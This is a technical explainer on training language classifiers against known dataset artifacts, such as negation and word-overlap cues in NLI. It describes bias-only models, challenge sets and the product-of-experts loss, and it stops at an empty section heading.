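# Training language models against known dataset artifacts with a bias-only model

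## Artifacts in training data and the idea of discounting them

Datasets for training language models often contain artifacts, surface cues that predict the correct label without the reasoning the task was meant to test. A model that learns such a cue can score well on data from the same source but fail on text where the cue doesn't predict the label. Debiasing with a bias-only model is a family of training methods for cues that are already known. The developer trains a small model to exploit the cue, uses its predictions while training a larger model, and then discards the small model. If this works, the larger model learns what the cue does not explain.

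Three research groups published versions of the idea in 2019. Most of the core experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used classifiers the size of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is much smaller than the systems of 2026. Researchers in this area call the cue a bias, a heuristic or a shortcut, more or less interchangeably, and "bias" here does not mean prejudice. A *known bias* is a cue that somebody has identified in advance and that predicts the label in the training data but is not expected to do so elsewhere.

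### Natural language inference and its cues

The usual test task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." This premise entails that there are at least three people on the dock. It is neutral towards the hypothesis that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, which might be true. It contradicts the hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of them.

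Crowd workers wrote these hypotheses, as well as all those in the two main training sets, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), whose premises are image captions, and its successor MultiNLI (MNLI), which covers more genres. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis per label. Workers wanted to go fast, and their shortcuts left patterns tied to each label. To write an entailed hypothesis, they dropped a number or replaced a specific word with a general one. For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause, and for a contradiction, they added a negation. The instructions may have made this worse. The example in the SNLI guidelines turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and *outdoors* and *animal* became markers of entailment throughout the corpus.

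Gururangan and colleagues tested how well a simple text classifier could predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test examples and 53.9% of MNLI's, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. The words *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* all point strongly to contradiction, but no single word accounts for much of this gain, since even the most predictive words are not very frequent.

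The other important cue is word overlap between the two sentences. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training set that fit this rule and 261 that break it. An example is *bias-aligned* if the bias predicts its correct label and *bias-conflicting* if it doesn't. The 261 bias-conflicting examples are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit those by learning a second cue about negation while keeping the first.

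### Two more tasks

In fact verification, the model reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Annotators produced the 185,445 claims in FEVER, the standard training set, by altering sentences from Wikipedia (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*). Altering a true sentence to make it false encourages annotators to add negations, as writing a contradiction does. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims are in claims labeled "refutes". Their BERT classifier reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label.

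Question paraphrase asks whether two questions mean the same thing. In the Quora Question Pairs set (QQP), which has some 400,000 real pairs, word overlap is a cue to the label because of how the pairs were sampled, not because of anyone's writing habits. The negative examples are mostly questions on related topics, which seldom share all their words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model to distinguish "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York".

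### How training picks up a cue

A classifier produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Here the loss is 0.41 if the correct label is entailment and 2.41 if it is contradiction. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is that label's probability, with one subtracted if the label is correct, so an example that the model already gets confidently right hardly changes its weights. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and continues training it on labelled examples for one task, adjusting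 its weights to reduce the average loss.

That loss does not depend on how the model arrived at its probability. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy dataset in which premise and hypothesis are strings of letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis exactly when their first letters match. In the training set, every entailed hypothesis also ends in an extra *c*. A standard model fitted the training set perfectly by looking for the *c*, but did no better than chance on a test set without it, even though every training example also followed the true rule.

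Two kinds of accuracy therefore matter. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. These data contain the same cue, so relying on it does not lower a model's accuracy there. The other kind is accuracy on a *challenge set*, a test set built so that a particular bias no longer predicts the label. Four challenge sets recur throughout the debiasing literature.

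- **HANS** tests word overlap in NLI. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and half the pairs are not entailments ("The doctors visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctors").
- **The "hard" splits** of SNLI and MNLI target cues inside the hypothesis, negation among them. Gururangan and colleagues kept the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.
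- **FEVER-Symmetric** makes the wording of the claim useless. For a claim and its evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair with the same label and the opposite facts, then crossed the two, so that every claim occurs once as supported and once as refuted.
- **PAWS** tests word overlap between questions. Zhang and colleagues swapped words within a sentence, kept the results that a language model scored as natural, and had five people judge each pair. The part drawn from QQP supplies the 677 test pairs.

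Making a hard split by removing every example that a cue predicts correctly does not make the cue neutral. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one drops every contradiction containing *no*, the word then mostly marks the other two labels, which is a new artifact in the opposite direction. So a model that ignores the cue may not get the best possible score on a hard split, and one that has learned to predict against the cue could score higher than it should.

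Ordinarily trained models show a large gap between the two accuracies. The HANS row below is an average of four BERT runs from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019). The PAWS row is from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019). DIIN is a neural NLI model from before BERT.

| Training set | Challenge set | Model | In-distribution accuracy | Challenge-set accuracy | Source |
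|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI hard | DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MNLI | HANS | BERT | 84.5% | 61.9% | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | Schuster and colleagues |
| QQP | PAWS | BERT | 91.3% | 32.2% | *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* |

The right-hand accuracies have different baselines. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, and McCoy and colleagues found that the four models they tested, including BERT, behaved roughly this way. All four were nearly always right on the bias-aligned half and mostly scored below 10% on the bias-conflicting half. BERT got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right. About 31% of the PAWS pairs from QQP are paraphrases, so 32.2% is close to what a model would score by calling every pair a paraphrase.

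Later models have narrowed the gap on HANS but not closed it. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that, after ordinary fine-tuning on a small subset of MNLI, a LLaMA model scored 39.2% and a Qwen model 45.1% on the bias-conflicting half. Both scores are far above BERT's 2019 figures but still below chance, perhaps partly because the training subset was small.

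A model may not use every cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to propose surface patterns as short executable tests, kept those that correlated with a label, and then edited each pattern out of real examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. Without any hints, their search rediscovered the overlap and negation cues in MNLI. Of ten cues, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the contradiction cues that BERT used. It is therefore worth checking that a model relies on a cue before training against it.

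### The two-stage recipe

The methods share a two-stage plan. First, the developer fits a *bias-only model*, which predicts the label using only the known bias, for instance from the hypothesis without the premise or from a few measures of word overlap. Then the *main model* trains on the same labelled examples with full access to the input, but the bias-only model's probabilities alter its loss. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses only the main model to make predictions at test time.

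If the premise is "A man is doing tricks on a skateboard" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is doing tricks", a hypothesis-only model already puts most of its probability on contradiction, which is correct. The altered loss includes that prediction, so the main model can reduce the loss only slightly on this example by learning which label *nobody* tends to go with. If the HANS pair about the doctors and the lawyer were a training example, a bias-only model that sees word overlap would wrongly predict entailment. Most of the loss would remain, and the main model could reduce it only by using something other than overlap, such as word order. Training therefore focuses less on bias-aligned examples and more on bias-conflicting ones, without anyone having to label which is which by hand.

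Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, presented this as an ensemble, a combination of two models' predictions, that exists only during training. They tested it on NLI, reading comprehension and questions about images. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached much the same procedure by having the main model fit the residual, meaning whatever the biased classifier has left unexplained. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models at once instead of one after the other, and block the bias-only model's loss from updating any weights that the two share. The papers refer to one another as concurrent work, and all three include the same core method, a product of the two models' probabilities. Three groups reached it within months, which suggests that the idea was fairly natural once HANS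 and the hypothesis-only results were known.

The recipe requires its user to have prior knowledge of the bias. All three groups assume that no challenge examples are available during training. He and colleagues formalize the problem using b(x), the biased features of an input x, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Those features may be just as common in the test data as in the training data, but the probability of the label given b(x) changes. Nobody can tell from the training data alone which correlations will change in this way, so the user has to specify b(x).

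### Why not erase the cue, or collect better data?

That definition also explains why the three groups did not remove the cue. The word *not* is part of a sentence's meaning, and a model that could not detect it would do very badly at NLI. The problem is that the word is too strongly associated with one label. Clark and colleagues contrast this with fairness research, which often aims to remove information such as gender, whereas the features behind dataset artifacts are essential to the task.

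*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) attaches a second classifier, the adversary, to the part of an NLI model that encodes the hypothesis. The adversary learns to predict the label from the hypothesis encoding alone. The method reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder is updated to make the adversary's predictions worse.

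Adversarial training lowered SNLI accuracy slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. It also lowered accuracy on the hard split, where a less biased model ought to improve, from 68.0% to 66.3%. When the researchers froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its output, that classifier did nearly as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, so the encoding still contained the cue even though the adversary could no longer use it. A classifier trained on an encoder with random weights still reached 63.3%, probably because the pretrained word vectors carry much of the cue by themselves. A harsher variant, which pairs hypotheses with random premises and penalises correct answers, did suppress the cue but reduced SNLI accuracy to 78.3% and hard-split accuracy to 55.6%.

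In their companion paper, Belinkov and colleagues report that these methods were more accurate than the baseline on 9 of 12 other NLI test sets, after tuning the strength of the adversary on each one. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues interpret the drop on the hard split as a sign that the methods removed useful information along with the cue. Training with a bias-only model changes only the loss and does not restrict what the main model encodes.

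Collecting better data is the more obvious remedy, and it works where it is feasible. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS training pairs to QQP, and BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33% to 85% with no loss on QQP. Clark and colleagues concede that some challenge sets, including HANS, are easy to solve by generating more training examples like those in the test. The reasons to use a bias-only model instead are that people can't always produce such examples in bulk, and that it makes use of large existing datasets.

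New data also bring their own problems. Annotators wrote the *Adversarial NLI* dataset over three rounds to fool the models of the time. Hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly on it, but models that see the full input do little better. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that a full RoBERTa model trained only on the new data scored 43.3% on the second round and 43.0% on the third, while one that saw only hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%.

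Having a language model write new data is cheap, but it seems to make artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' data, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote some version of "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

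## The bias-only model and what it may see

A bias-only model should predict the label exactly as well as the known bias allows, so building one requires choosing which parts of the input it receives. That choice depends on what counts as a bias, and He and colleagues give the most precise definition.

### A formal definition

They split an input x into the biased features b(x), such as particular word choices, and the rest, g(x), which has a stable relation to the label, as the meaning of the two sentences does. They assume that b(x) and g(x) are independent given the label y, so the probability of a training example factors into three parts:

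$$p(x, y) = p(g(x) \mid y)\; p(y \mid b(x))\; p(b(x))$$

Two of these parts stay the same in the test distribution q, where q(g(x) | y) = p(g(x) | y) and q(b(x)) = p(b(x)). Only the link between cue and label differs, so q(y | b(x)) ≠ p(y | b(x)).

For example, Proebsting and Poliak list "Nobody" among the words that predict the label in SNLI, where 93% of its 592 occurrences are in examples labeled contradiction. Suppose the word is just as frequent in the text a deployed system receives, but only a third of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. Then p(b(x)) is unchanged and p(y | b(x)) for contradiction falls from 0.93 to 0.33, although the word's meaning is the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) similarly describes negation as a cue that goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

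The clean split is an idealization. Clark and colleagues point out that it is usually impossible to construct a view of an example that contains everything except the bias. For instance, removing "nobody" from "Nobody is sleeping" produces a different sentence. Clark and colleagues also think the independence assumption will often be too strong.

### Insufficient features

The developer has no test examples that would reveal b(x), so He and colleagues instead use what they call insufficient features, I(x). These are some part or summary of the input that should not be enough to determine the label, and the standard case is the hypothesis without its premise. They train an ordinary classifier on I(x) and assume that any example it predicts well exhibits the bias, meaning that p(y | I(x)) is high in training but q(y | I(x)) would be low at test time.

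They acknowledge that the stand-in may miss some of the bias and may include information that the task needs. Clark and colleagues instead define the bias-only model by its behavior, as one that does well on the training data and is likely to do very badly on the out-of-domain test. The developer can use any kind of predictor that fits this definition.

Some bias-only models receive only part of the input. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give theirs the hypothesis for NLI and the claim for fact verification. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a model that receives only the evidence.

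**Word overlap.** A hypothesis-only model cannot measure overlap, so work on HANS needs hand-made features. Clark and colleagues use a shallow linear classifier with five:

- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether all its words occur in the premise
- the percentage of its words that do
- the average distance between the words of one sentence and their nearest match in the other, measured on word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together)
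- the largest of those distances

For the HANS pair about the doctors and the lawyer, the percentage is 100 and both distances are zero. The classifier receives the same input as it would if the hypothesis were an exact copy of the premise, except for the subsequence feature.

Two adjustments limit this classifier to separating entailment from non-entailment, the only distinction HANS tests. Clark and colleagues force it to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so if entailment gets 0.80, the other two get 0.10 each. They also reweight the data so that entailments and non-entailments have the same total weight. Otherwise the classifier could learn that two thirds of MNLI's examples are not entailments, which has nothing to do with overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use similar features and add whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree.

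**Bags of words.** A bag-of-words model uses which words occur but not their order. He and colleagues add up the word vectors of each sentence and feed the two sums, their difference and their product to a one-layer network. Their third design, with handcrafted features, sums the vectors of hypothesis words that occur in the premise separately from those that do not. It also uses a measure of overlap, the difference in length, and whether the hypothesis contains "not" or "n't".

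In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the answer is a span of a passage, and models tend to pick text from the sentence that most resembles the question. Clark and colleagues imitate this with a bias-only model that scores each sentence against the question using TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so the model can choose a sentence but not an answer within it. For questions about images, the bias-only model receives only the question's type, one of 65 categories based on its first few words, such as "What color is". Clark and colleagues also removed either all questions about people or all questions about places from the training set of a trivia dataset. For that dataset, the bias-only model receives the output of a tagger that labels names as persons, locations and so on.

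### How much these models get right

He and colleagues report the accuracy of their three biased classifiers on ordinary held-out data.

| Classifier | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis only (BERT) | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Handcrafted features | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Bag of words | 81.2% | 66.1% |

The hypothesis-only figures depend on how the model is trained, since the much simpler classifier of Gururangan and colleagues did better than this BERT model on both datasets.

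The bag-of-words figure is harder to interpret. Decomposable Attention, a full NLI model from 2016 that compares words across the two sentences but ignores their order, scored 85.3% on SNLI in the same experiments, only about four points more. The small gap seems more likely to mean that a bag of words contains a good deal of legitimate evidence than that nearly everything the full model learned was an artifact. If the premise contains "asleep" and the hypothesis "awake", contradiction is a sensible guess whatever the order of the words. He and colleagues likewise note that a bag of words narrows down what a sentence could mean, though it doesn't fix the meaning. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues believe the same of the hypothesis alone. If a bias-only model has access to such evidence, training discounts it along with the artifact.

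One way to check a design is to run the bias-only model on a challenge set, where it ought to fail. He and colleagues' handcrafted-feature classifier labeled every HANS pair as entailment, so it had captured the overlap bias precisely. Their hypothesis-only classifier did about as well on HANS as its ordinary accuracy would suggest, so it had captured no overlap bias. The check has limits, though. They also tried a stress test that appends phrases like "and false is not true" to the sentences. The handcrafted features include negation and overlap, yet that classifier's scores did not fall much. They suspect that the added phrases affect models in some other way.

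### A partial-input model that fails

A high score from a bias-only model does not prove that everything the model learned is bias, and a low score does not prove that the data are free of artifacts. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that a hypothesis-only model clearly beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. The other four may still have artifacts that the model did not detect.

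Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a counterexample. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis of SNLI, so that the pair of codes identifies the label:

| | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise code A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise code C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
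| **Premise code E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code occurs once with each label, so neither code alone helps predict the label. A model that receives both sentences can classify every example correctly by memorizing the nine combinations of codes, without understanding any English.

Real data contain something similar. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The two words don't contradict each other, but the training set has several captions of a child smiling at a camera paired with hypotheses that the child is crying. The hypothesis-only model answered entailment, and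 the model with the extra word correctly answered contradiction.

In debiasing, a bias-only model that sees only the hypothesis would treat the crying boy as a hard, unbiased example. The main model could still get it right through an artifact, and the training method would not discourage that. Feng and colleagues also cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose wrong answers meant to fool partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT solved it easily when given the full input.

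*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) both point out that a partial-input model's success shows that a cue exists but not that a model trained on the full input relies on it.

### Who decides that a cue is spurious?

A negation word can be a bias and still matter to the label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) separate two properties that the word "spurious" conflates. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing it with something else that fits the context would change an example's label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the first example's label. They call a feature spurious to the degree that it is not sufficient.

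By this definition, a director's name in a film review is spurious and unnecessary, since replacing "Spielberg" doesn't change the review's sentiment. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is spurious but necessary. The sentence contradicts the premise that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, but a reader couldn't tell without knowing whether "not" is there. Word overlap is also necessary. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but changing almost any shared word in only one sentence, such as "actor" to "teacher", breaks the entailment.

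Joshi and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by using RoBERTa and two cues in MNLI, word overlap and an artificial "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. For each cue, they split the pairs into two groups, those with high and low overlap or those with and without "!!". They balanced the labels within each group so that the cue predicted nothing, then trained on one group and tested on the other. With "!!", it made little difference which group the model had trained on. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, particularly the entailments. They attribute this to the two groups requiring different knowledge. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, while low-overlap ones may require facts about the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. They also deleted each cue from the model's internal representation. Deleting "!!" had no significant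 effect on accuracy, but deleting overlap caused a large drop on high-overlap non-entailments, which are the examples debiasing is supposed to help.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should be informative about the label in a language understanding task, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a positive review. Competent speakers know that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so they do not judge by that word alone.

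They model biased annotation as rejection. Annotators think of an example, and if a certain word occurs with the "wrong" label, they discard it with probability r and think of another. With two labels, the share of the word's occurrences that have the favored label becomes 1/(2 − r). Without bias this is 0.5, and with r = 0.9 it is 0.91. Collecting more data the same way doesn't bring it down. It only makes the deviation easier to detect, using the statistic

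$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) / n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias and n the number of occurrences. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. For "Nobody", with a share of 0.93 and 592 occurrences, z is about 31. For "sleeping", which Proebsting and Poliak put at 0.84 with 1,747 occurrences, it is about 45, so the weaker cue is the better established one. Gardner and colleagues found that even "for" and "to" deviate significantly in SNLI, towards neutral. Models pick up these milder cues as well. Given a single word and nothing else, a model trained on SNLI gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, for words with a high z than for words with a low one.

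Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this criterion rules out too much. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, every word is uninformative only if topics are perfectly balanced and exactly half the reviews of each sentiment use a negated verb.

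A causal criterion, based on whether changing the word changes the label, does better with "pizza". But it cannot separate "isn't" from "delicious", because changing either can reverse the sentiment. So neither criterion singles out negation, the cue that started much of this research. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge.

In practice, the developer decides what the bias-only model may see, and knowledge of the test set easily influences that decision. Clark and colleagues built a second version of their TF-IDF model for SQuAD that ignores pronouns and numbers, because the distractor sentences in the adversarial test set never contain the question's pronouns or numbers. This version gave better results, as they expected, but a developer who didn't know how the test set was made would have had no reason to build it.

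The developer can choose I(x) without settling the philosophical question, however. Because the main model can still use the cue, the developer only has to predict that the cue's link to the label will be weaker outside the training set. This prediction is safe for negation in crowdsourced NLI, even though negation is informative, but much less safe for a bag of words. If it is wrong, the main model learns less from useful examples.

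### Two examples

Two invented NLI examples make it possible to compare the training methods on the same numbers. Both hypotheses begin with "Nobody".

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A man is sleeping on a bench. | Nobody is sleeping. | contradiction | bias-aligned |
| **B** | The room is empty. | Nobody is in the room. | entailment | bias-conflicting |

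Suppose the bias-only model sees only whether the hypothesis contains "nobody". It must then make the same prediction for both examples: entailment 0.05, neutral 0.05, contradiction 0.90. The 0.90 is a round number close to the 0.93 for "Nobody" in SNLI. A real hypothesis-only model would also use the word "sleeping" in A and be slightly more confident there.

The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 in A and 0.05 in B, so its cross-entropy loss is 0.11 on A and 3.00 on B. The debiasing methods use these probabilities and not just the top label, so a bias-only model that is overconfident or too powerful can do harm, as can combining several bias-only models.

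The main model has to learn to read "nobody" together with the premise rather than ignore it. Replacing the word with "somebody" makes A an entailment and B a contradiction, so both labels depend on it.

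## Product-of-experts training

The most direct way to bring the bias-only model into training is to multiply its probabilities by the main model's. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, introduced this kind of product for a different purpose. He wanted to describe complicated data, such as images of faces, by combining many simple models, which he called experts. If one averages the experts' distributions, the result can't be sharper than the individual experts. Hinton instead multiplied their probabilities and rescaled the result to add up to one:

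$$p(d) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(d)}{\sum_c \prod_m f_m(c)}$$

Here f_m(d) is the probability that expert m gives to a data point d, and the sum is over all possible data points c. Each expert only has to rule out some of the possibilities. In a model of sentences, one expert could check that tenses agree and another that nouns and verbs agree in number. An expert can waste probability on bad sentences as long as the other experts waste theirs on different ones.

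Most of the difficulty in Hinton's paper comes from the denominator, because summing over all possible images is infeasible. A classifier avoids this problem because it sums only over labels, and NLI has three. Hinton keeps all his experts, and his simulations suggested that letting them specialize separately before combining them tends to give poor solutions. In debiasing, by contrast, one expert specializes in the cue on purpose, and the developer discards it afterwards.

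### The loss

Let p be the main model's probabilities for the labels of a training example and b the bias-only model's. Product-of-experts (PoE) training computes the ensemble's probabilities as

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

and uses the cross-entropy of the ensemble, −log p̂ for the correct label, as the loss. Clark and colleagues call this the bias product. He and colleagues add the two models' logits, which gives the same result, because log p differs from the main model's logits by a constant that is the same for every label, and the softmax ignores such constants.

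Suppose 20 training hypotheses contain "nobody". Eighteen are contradictions like example A, one is an entailment like example B, and one is neutral. The bias-only model matches these shares exactly, predicting 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 each for entailment and neutral. The table compares a main model that assigns each label a probability of one third with a main model that has learned the cue and makes the same predictions as the bias-only model.

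| Main model | Loss | A | B | Average over the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ordinary | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Copies the cue | ordinary | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Uniform | PoE | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Copies the cue | PoE | 0.01 | 5.79 | 0.58 |

With the ordinary loss, learning the cue reduces the average loss from 1.10 to 0.39. With the PoE loss, the average is already 0.39 before the main model has learned anything, and learning the cue raises it. The main model can get below 0.39 only by using something other than "nobody" to tell the 18 contradictions from the other two examples.

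### Two stages or one

Clark et al. and He et al. first train the bias-only model and freeze it. They then compute the loss on the ensemble but update only the main model's parameters. Both models train on the same examples, so a bias-only model that memorized them would be confident and correct even on bias-conflicting ones, and the main model would have nothing left to learn. Clark et al. therefore warn against overfitting the bias-only model, though they consider most such models too simple for this to be an issue.

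Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models in one run with two losses. The bias-only model minimizes its own cross-entropy, and the main model minimizes the PoE loss. To debias BERT on hypothesis cues, they use a small bias-only network with hidden layers of 768, 384 and 192 units. The two models may share an encoder, the part that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers block the bias-only loss's gradient from reaching this encoder because it would train the encoder to represent the cue more clearly, and the main model could then pick up the cue from it.

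Joint training is more convenient because it takes one run instead of two, but the bias-only model changes throughout training. At the start its predictions are probably close to uniform, and PoE with a uniform bias-only model is just ordinary training, so the main model may learn some of the cue before the correction takes effect. Joint training is also harder to analyze. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) focuses mostly on two-stage methods because the bias-only model's influence is difficult to quantify when both models are changing.

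No experiment cleanly compares joint and two-stage training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 66.3% on HANS for joint training, close to the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues report for two stages. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran published code with six random seeds and got 63.6% for joint PoE and 68.0% for a version with a frozen bias-only model. But that bias-only model was a different one, a very small relative of BERT, so the gap may have nothing to do with joint training. Their results for several methods also differed a good deal from the published ones.

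### Why multiply?

Clark and colleagues justify the product with a short derivation. Let xᵇ be the biased part of an example x, which He and colleagues write as b(x), and let x⁻ᵇ be a view of x that contains everything else. The goal is to model p(y | x⁻ᵇ), the probability of the label y given everything except the bias.

1. Since the two views together contain all of x, p(y | x) = p(y | xᵇ, x⁻ᵇ).
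2. Bayes' rule, applied while holding x⁻ᵇ fixed, makes this proportional to p(y | x⁻ᵇ) p(xᵇ | y, x⁻ᵇ).
3. Assume that xᵇ and x⁻ᵇ are independent given the label. Once the label is known, x⁻ᵇ then provides no further information about xᵇ, and the second factor becomes p(xᵇ | y).
4. Bayes' rule again turns p(xᵇ | y) into p(y | xᵇ) p(xᵇ) / p(y).
5. The factor p(xᵇ) is the same for every label, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled.

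The result is

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}$$

Developers usually can't construct x⁻ᵇ and train a model on it. But ordinary training estimates p(y | x), and a bias-only model can estimate p(y | xᵇ). If the bias-only model supplies its factor and the product is trained to fit p(y | x), the main model is left to learn the remaining factor.

The third step makes the strongest assumption about the data. In real data, the rest of the example often indicates whether the cue is reliable, and the learned-mixin method tries to handle such cases.

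Clark and colleagues also drop the class prior p(y), the overall frequency of each label. On MNLI the three labels are about equally common, so dividing by p(y) changes almost nothing. In reading comprehension the labels are positions in a passage, and their bias-only model can't easily learn a preference for particular positions. For questions about images, they want the main model to lose its preference for common answers anyway. These reasons don't apply when a dataset's classes are unequal and will appear in the same proportions in use. In that case, the developer can keep the prior by adding log b − log p(y) to the main model's log-probabilities instead of log b alone.

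### What the main model converges to

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones in the training distribution. Under PoE the prediction is the ensemble's, so with enough data and a flexible enough main model, p̂ₖ approaches p(k | x). Dividing by the bias-only model's probabilities gives the main model:

$$p_k \;\propto\; \frac{p(k \mid x)}{b_k}$$

Xiong and colleagues state this optimum and use it to define when the method works. If b equals p(y | xᵇ), the derivation above shows that the main model's probabilities are proportional to p(y | x⁻ᵇ) / p(y). When the classes are equally common, this is the model Clark and colleagues wanted.

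Suppose a third example contains "nobody" and has a vague premise. Someone who knew nothing about annotators' habits would assign a probability of 0.50 to entailment and 0.25 to each of the other labels. In the training distribution, the cue shifts these probabilities to about 0.10 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.86 for contradiction, so an ordinarily trained model would learn to answer "contradiction". Dividing the shifted probabilities by the bias-only model's 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 and rescaling gives back 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

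In examples A and B, however, the two sentences settle the label. If p(y | x) is 1 for the correct label, it is still 1 after dividing by any b above zero and renormalizing, so PoE and ordinary training have the same optimum. The optimum therefore explains what PoE does for ambiguous examples, such as the many NLI pairs that human annotators disagree about, but not why PoE would help with HANS, where the labels are clear-cut. Any improvement there has to come from how a model with limited data and training time reaches its solution, which depends on the gradient.

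### The special case of class frequencies

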